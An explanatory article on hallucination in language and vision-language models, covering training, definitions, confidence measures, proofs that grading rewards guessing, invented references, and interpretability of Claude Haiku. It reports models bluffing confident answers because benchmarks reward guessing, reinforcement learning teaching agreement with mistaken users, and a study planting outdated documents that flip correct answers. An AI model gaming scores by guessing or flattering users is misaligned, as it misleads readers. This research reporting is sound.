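# Hallucination from over-generalised patterns in language models and vision-language models

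## How language models learn patterns and what counts as hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, where it picks up regularities such as which words follow which, which facts go with which names, and how a biography or a court ruling usually runs. These regularities are mostly useful, but the model sometimes writes a plausible statement that is false, or that neither its input nor its training data supports. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. One explanation for many hallucinations is over-generalisation, in which the model applies a learned regularity to a case where it does not hold.

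### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which correspond roughly to words, except that longer or rarer words break into several pieces. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, their survey of more than 250 studies, give "preposterous" as an example: it might come out as "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A typical vocabulary holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

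p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the lecture slides of Vassar College (2025), the "correct" next word just means the one that occurs in the text.

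Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives these probabilities to three continuations (the figures are invented, and the missing 0.05 goes to all other tokens):

| If the training text continues with | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 3.00 |

After each example, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If the training text has "Melbourne", the adjustment makes "Melbourne" more likely, and it is large because the model gave that word so little probability. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If nine in ten training sentences of this form have "Canberra" and one in ten has "Sydney", the average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and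 0.1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would be closer to the facts about Australia but would raise the average loss to 0.47.

The program writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts between the two, and high temperatures go beyond plain sampling by making the probabilities more equal. With the figures in the table, greedy decoding produces "Canberra" every time, while plain random sampling produces "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten.

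### Three stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token on as much text as its developers can gather. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the pretraining data of common small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens. Wikipedia contains about 6 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the smallest of those datasets, so most of the rest has to come from the open web, including forum arguments and made-up stories.

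Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, list popular fine-tuning datasets with 1,000 to 210,000 examples. The model learns to respond like an assistant during this stage, but it gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a second model, the reward model, to score responses roughly as human raters would, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Some argue that training and testing reward guessing over abstention, such as answering "I don't know".

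### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" first had a positive meaning. In computer vision around 2000, it meant adding plausible detail to an image, for example to sharpen a blurred face. Later work on image captions and machine translation used it for a kind of error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives what became the standard definition, output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

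That definition suits summaries and translations, where a source exists. Ji and colleagues classify the errors by how they relate to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that never mentions China. Because the added sentence may well be true, Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world).

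A chatbot often has only a question and no source text to work from, and attention has moved to errors about the world. Zhang and colleagues call these fact-conflicting hallucinations. In their example, a model named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was Dulce of Barcelona. They also identify two other kinds of hallucination, in which output conflicts with the user's input or with what the model wrote earlier. An example of the second is an answer about the head of the NBA that starts with Adam Silver and then switches to his predecessor, Stern.

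Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what answers are checked against and which source takes priority when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable statements as hallucinations, while Liu and colleagues would label them unknown, so two teams could report quite different error rates for the same output.

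In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident error should be called a hallucination, because a hedged answer warns the reader that it may be wrong. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and four had done so in their own work.

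Kim and colleagues also propose a test for the cause of an error, which repeats the question in other words or with different decoding settings, without adding any hint. If some version produces the right answer, the fact was available to the model but something else overrode it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a wrong answer and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and suspect that the fact is missing or out of reach. The labels stabilise after about ten paraphrases. The test cannot identify what overrode the fact in a semantic illusion, and an error labelled a confabulation may turn out to be a semantic illusion once somebody finds the right wording.

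Not everyone accepts the word "hallucination". Some prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, because it does not suggest that the program perceives anything. *Confabulation* (2024) explains this advantage but concedes that both words treat software as if it were a patient. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) prefers "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard to truth, because a model generates true and false sentences by the same process. That description of the process is correct, as the loss calculation above shows, but it does not explain why the process gets some questions wrong and others right.

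### Generalising too far and not far enough

Because words can be combined in endless ways, almost every request to a language model is new in its exact wording, and a model that could only repeat its training text would be close to useless. It has to apply patterns learned from that text to new sentences. This is how it can complete an unfamiliar sentence, or write a passable letter to a landlord about a boiler that no training document mentions.

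According to Chang and Bergen, any pattern that helps a model predict the next token can influence its predictions too little or too much. The model can apply the pattern to too few or too many cases, and the pattern's effect can be too weak or too strong.

A model at the extreme of under-generalisation memorises every training example word for word and produces random tokens for anything else. A model at the extreme of over-generalisation always writes the most common token, "the", or predicts each word from only the one before it. Real models pass through both of these over-generalised states early in pretraining, but only temporarily. Milder forms of under- and over-generalisation persist. Chang and Bergen class it as under-generalisation of a fact when a model recalls the fact under one phrasing but not another, and as over-generalisation of a crude rule when the model fails to recall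 the fact and instead produces a word that merely belongs to the same topic.

As the second example suggests, the two errors often occur together. The model applies a broad rule because the narrower one that should have corrected it was too weak. The rule that a country's most famous city is its capital works for France, Japan and Egypt, but a model needs a specific, well-learned fact about Australia to override it.

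A weakness of this scheme is that almost any wrong answer can be described afterwards as one pattern applied too broadly or another not applied broadly enough. To explain errors with it, researchers have to name the pattern in advance and show that the errors follow it. Chang and Bergen offer the scheme as a way of viewing results that others had obtained for other reasons. Their survey also covers English-language models before task-specific fine-tuning, while most people now use models that have been through all three stages.

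Many hallucinations have other causes. The training data may contain the falsehood, which the model then reproduces accurately. A fact may have changed since the developers collected the text. The data may also lack the relevant information, as with a private company's internal records. Reinforcement learning on human ratings can teach a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Random sampling can pick a poor token even when the model ranked a better one first, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that greedy decoding does better than sampling on several benchmarks.

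In practice, these causes mix with over-generalisation. In the Australian example, sampling selects "Sydney" three times in ten because the model gave it a probability of 0.30, and that probability may come from the famous-city rule. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists knowledge overshadowing, where a frequent association suppresses a rarer condition stated in the question, alongside outdated data and decoding. It also relays a proof that every computable model must answer some questions wrongly. The proof constructs a set of true answers that differ from whatever the model produces, so it applies equally to a model that over-generalises and one that memorises, and does not help to tell the causes apart.

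### Three measures of confidence

"Confident" can refer to several different quantities. The first is token probability, which researchers read off from the model's own calculations. For an answer y₁, …, y_T to a question x, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, use the negative log-likelihood

U = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + ln P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)]

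where a lower U means higher confidence. Length distorts it. Three tokens at 0.9 each give an answer a probability of 0.73, and ten such tokens give it 0.35, although the model was equally sure at every step. Many studies therefore take an average per token, or look at a single-token answer.

A second measure is agreement between answers. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times with random sampling switched on and checks how similar the answers are. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several runs per question, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time will look reliable.

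The third measure is the model's own rating, a number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" that it writes next to its answer. These ratings tend to be too high. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Its average confidence was 98.8%, but it got 65% right. They also tested how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Token probability scored 0.84, agreement 0.79 and the model's own rating 0.70.

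Larger comparisons mostly agree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, examined calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If calibration is good, about 80% of the answers rated at 80% confidence are right. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement, verbal hedges and stated numbers. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier studies with conflicting results and shows that the best method can depend on how the measurement is done, even when the answers stay the same.

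The three measures of confidence do not seem interchangeable. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in a model's stated confidence. A finding that a model "was confident" while hallucinating therefore means little unless we know which measure the experimenters used.

### Images and reasoning chains

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and writes text about them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model, and a connection between them. According to *LRCP* (2026), the connection is most commonly a projector, a small component that converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for text tokens.

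Google's Gemma 3 shows the steps, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder receives an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 4,096 patches. It computes a list of numbers for each patch. The system then averages neighbouring patches until 256 remain, and the projector converts these into 256 visual tokens, each standing for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The visual tokens go into the prompt with the words of the question. From there the model predicts the next text token as before, except that every probability now depends on the image as well:

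p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(yⱼ | image, question, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

This formula does not force the model to use the image. The language model starts joint training with what it has already learned from text. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual two stages of this training, in which the first changes only the projector and the second changes both the projector and the language model. The model's language prior is what it would be likely to write without the picture. A kitchen scene, for example, makes "refrigerator" a likely word whether or not a refrigerator is there. Liu and colleagues describe a distinction in the research between errors in which a strong prior overrides the visual evidence and errors in which the system misreads the picture. Only the first kind could be over-generalisation from text.

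A reasoning chain is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Early on, users got one by adding "think step by step" to the prompt, which Chang and Bergen report as effective in models with over 100 billion parameters. Many current models write one unprompted. The model predicts each token of the chain as it does any other output, and each token then becomes context for the ones after it. This lets the model work through problems in stages that it could not solve in one step. However, a false statement in the chain also becomes part of the input for what follows. In a vision-language model, the context for the final answer includes a long stretch of the model's own text as well as the 256 image tokens.

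The ten cases that follow concern how far confident, unsupported text can be traced to patterns applied beyond their range. For the reason given above, an error that merely looks like a pattern applied too broadly is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when experimenters control the pattern, for example by planting it in the training data or varying how common it is, and the errors rise and fall with it.

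## Guessed birthdays and invented references

After the words "was born on", a language model gives most of its probability to dates, because dates follow those words in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a person's birthday from other text if the date was missing from its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

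They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation:

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| The dissertation itself | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
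| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |

Every answer has the right form. GPT-4o's also has the right university, a year that is off by one and a title from the right area of the field. It could get this close because a dissertation title, unlike a birthday, is partly predictable from a person's later work. Both errors can be called over-generalisation, because the models lacked the specific fact but still gave a specific answer, as they would for a famous person. The missing fact alone does not explain the errors, since a model that lacks a fact could also answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues set out to prove why it so often gives a wrong answer instead.

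### From judging a text to writing one

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing with the easier-to-analyse task of deciding whether a finished text is valid. The proof divides a set of plausible texts into |V| valid ones, which form the set V, and |E| errors, which form the set E. The probabilities of texts in the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, are p, and the probabilities the model has learned are p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

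Now set an exam. Half of the items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this exam if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and as "error" otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv, where the letters stand for "Is It Valid". Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

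The last term, δ, is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true total probability.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the exam mistakes on each side of the threshold. The mistakes above it are errors that the model rates too highly. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The mistakes below the threshold are valid texts that the model rates too low. The exam contains them at half their training probability, so doubling their share of the exam gives their full training probability. If δ is small, the model gives texts below the threshold at least about that much probability in total. The valid texts there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most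 1/|E|, and the rest of the probability is on errors.

A model must make errors wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart, regardless of its architecture or whether it was trained by next-token prediction. Modern models make few spelling mistakes, which are easy to recognise.

Judging can be hard because no pattern exists, as with birthdays, or because the model is too crude to represent the pattern that does exist. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the trigram model, a standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences, and if the sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A better model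 fixes this very pure form of over-generalisation, but it doesn't help with a birthday absent from its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the inequality leads to a number that one could in principle count in the training data. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024, and the 2025 proof adds questions and the option of abstaining.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but 20 million of the statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is then 20%.

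If we remove one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement mentions the same person, because 20% of the statements are singletons. A new question from the same distribution as the training statements is in nearly the same position as the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much is unseen from how much has been seen only once. The training data make every date equally likely for these people, so a guess is right one time in 365. If the model answers these questions with a date as often as such questions are answered in its training text, it will be wrong on 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions.

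The exact theorem allows for bad luck in the sample. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, here 364. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million examples it would drop to about 8%, so "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple method that memorises every birthday in the data and guesses the others, and it stays below about 20.1% in the larger example.

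The model may answer questions about the singletons correctly, since it could memorise all of them. Their number is only used to estimate how many other people are missing from the data. The figure also depends on the assumption that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate will be far lower for someone who asks only about Einstein and far higher for someone who asks about their neighbours.

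### Calibration and the model that always abstains

The bound needs δ to be small, which is a weak form of calibration. The texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold must have about the same total probability under the model as in the training data, but their individual probabilities need not be right.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at s = 1 has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached its minimum. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

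A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and the bound allows this because δ is large. Suppose the training text gives a date for 90% of birthday questions and an abstention for the other 10%. The abstaining model puts all its probability on abstention, so δ is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. It also classifies every correct date as invalid, which makes 2 × err_iiv equal to 0.9. The two terms cancel, so the bound is zero. However, the model has a very high pretraining loss because it gives no probability to the dates that occur in the text.

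Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, but the DeepSeek-V3 they tested was a chat model with further training, so something else must explain why it still guessed.

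### Breadth against correctness

Other proofs concern learners that do find a pattern and must decide how far it extends. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024, and Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas in 2025, studied a learner that sees valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise these results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training examples will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

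Suppose a learner has seen 4, 8, 20 and 36, and the hidden rule is either "multiples of four" or "even numbers". If it writes only multiples of four, it is safe under both rules, but it misses half of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". If it also writes numbers like 6, it can produce more of the valid numbers under that rule, but it risks an error. In this case, one more example, such as 10, would show that the rule is "even numbers". The impossibility results concern families of languages in which some narrower rule remains compatible with the examples, however many the learner has seen.

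This is closer to over-generalisation than the birthday proof is, because the error is to extend a real pattern too far. It is also more abstract. These results describe idealised learners and do not predict how often a given chatbot will be wrong.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The second argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is that the tests used after pretraining reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. On a thousand such questions, guessing earns about three points and produces about 997 false statements, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their test scores will tend to keep the one that guesses.

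Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale suggests that answering "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to write into the question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. If q is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

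q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores 0. Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t) gives q − t, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when q is above t. The table shows the expected score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
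| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. Some school exams also penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little effect when every other leaderboard rewards bluffing.

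The arithmetic is clearly correct, but it is less certain that it explains how real chatbots behave, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. The argument also does not identify the mechanism inside a model that determines whether it answers or abstains. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since a date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a century, and a hedged answer fits no category.

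Opinions also differ on where penalties belong. Kalai and colleagues would add them to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, shares their complaint about factual questions but considers attempts that might fail useful in coding. That seems right when a programmer can run the code and discard what doesn't work, but a reader can't test a guessed birthday that way.

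### What web search changes

A model with web search can look the birthday up. Once the date is in its input, the singleton rate of the training data no longer limits what it can get right. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, and that search does not help with errors unrelated to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1 found the correct count, one, by spelling the word out in a reasoning chain.

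Early products with retrieval support the first half of this. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described tests of legal research tools that look up cases before they answer. The tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, but they still hallucinated on at least one query in six. They date from the GPT-4 era, so the figure is weak evidence about current tools.

Search also introduces a different kind of error, in which the model has a source that is wrong for the question. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this by giving models one outdated document on a question whose accepted answer had changed.

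*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when given a bad document, abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without any document. The models abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers on software questions, between 17% and 35% depending on the model. The experimenters supplied the bad document on purpose, so these figures measure how much damage such a document can do but not how often a live search returns one.

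Sometimes it is unclear which source is right. Stanford HAI describes an audit of six chatbots with web access in which one question was about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors. The auditors' answer, 7%, came from a BBC Hindi article. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The auditors counted this as an error, although the chatbot had relied on a published figure rather than inventing one.

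### Error rates in late 2026

The best-known running measure of guessing is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to the penalty of 1 in the table above. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

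The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The difference of 12 points is the share of questions it answered wrongly. The other entries below are calculated from published figures in the same way.

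| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer than half as many wrong answers per hundred questions as Claude 4.1 Opus, although its hallucination rate is higher. It was also tested on a harder set, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its behaviour on questions it cannot answer has hardly improved, and it still answers more than half of them wrongly.

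Other models do much better on this measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and Artificial Analysis recorded 1% for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, on the older question set. A low rate therefore doesn't indicate wide knowledge, but it does show that a model can decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong, as Kalai and colleagues argued it could.

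The scoring has begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's main ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model gives 50 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 35 refusals out of 100, replacing one refusal with a guess raises its expected score under these weights only if the guess has a better than 59% chance of being right. The same ranking gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a test of expert questions where a wrong guess still carries no penalty.

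### References that do not exist

An invented reference is the same kind of error as in the dissertation question, on a larger scale. The model has learned how authors, title, journal and year fit together, and it can produce a reference that follows this pattern even when no such work exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), they found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated.

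Some invented references have reached the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works can't be found this way because the title is garbled or the publisher is obscure, and the share of these was fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as a baseline and count only the excess.

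| Collection | Estimated share of references that do not exist, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 such references in 2025. The method cannot show that a language model wrote any particular one. The evidence for a link to language models is the timing and the finding that fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more non-existent references. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, which suggests that authors accepted suggested lists of real and invented references without checking each one. Among preprints that Zhao and colleagues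 traced to journal publication, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the published version.

When invented references named real people, those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. This would be expected if models fill the author slot with names that appear often in the reference's field. Models reproduce other regularities less well. Invented references list smaller teams and less often put the senior researcher last, which is the convention in many fields. The evidence for over-generalisation is therefore better here than for birthdays, although this study did not control what the models were trained on.

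*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* takes a different view of the cause.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls invented citations an induced problem, because ten models produced no formal citation in any of 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request one. This narrows down when the error occurs, but it hardly conflicts with Kalai and colleagues, whose models also invented a birthday only when asked for one. In the same audit of 69,557 citations, keeping only those that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. When a fact follows no pattern, guesses about it vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did, so agreement is a good sign that the cited work exists. This filter probably also removes real but little-known works that only one model cites.

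The newest models have largely stopped inventing references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the prompts from the 2023 study to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation. Across 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, they class the original finding as expired, meaning the trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Some models still invent references. Hallucinations in niche subjects, where a fact is more likely to appear once or never in the training data, have weakened but not disappeared.

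## How a familiar name makes a model answer instead of declining

Scoring that rewards guesses may explain why chatbots guess, but not why the same chatbot can decline one question and invent an answer to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They found internal signals that push Haiku towards declining any question, and others that cancel this push when the question contains a familiar name. A name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

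### Finding and changing features

A language model computes with many small units called neurons, which are hard to interpret individually because one neuron may be active for several unrelated topics. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that usually correspond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. They label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, so a label like "known answer" is a human judgement.

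To find features in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates it using 30 million features instead of neurons, with only a few active at a time. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they make up the difference with a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, into the replacement model without explaining them.

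They can use this model to trace how much each active feature strengthens or weakens the others and the next token. For the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the path describes the replacement model, they tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku wrote "Sacramento".

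### A default of declining

No well-known person is named Michael Batkin. Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", as a model fresh from pretraining might. When someone asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning had taught it to avoid such guesses in a chat.

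Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to produce the first word of its apology. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question. The tokens of Batkin's name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but these are too weak to outweigh the "can't answer" features.

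If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or weakened the "known answer" and "known entity" features on four questions. The third question mentions Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

| Question | Normal answer | Change to the "known" features | Answer after the change |
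|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Name one paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | A hallucinated answer |
| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper by other people | Weakened substantially | Declines |

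Activating the "unknown name" features unexpectedly failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher known for his work on deep learning. Haiku credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features.

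Once Haiku starts to answer, a famous deep learning paper is a sensible guess for a deep learning researcher, much as GPT-4o's version of Kalai's dissertation title came from the right area. Haiku's more important error is answering at all. People whose names appear often in the training text usually appear there with many facts, so a familiar name is a fairly good sign that the model can answer a question about them. That holds for a question about Jordan's sport but not for one about Karpathy's papers. Haiku over-generalises by answering as if recognising a name meant knowing the fact.

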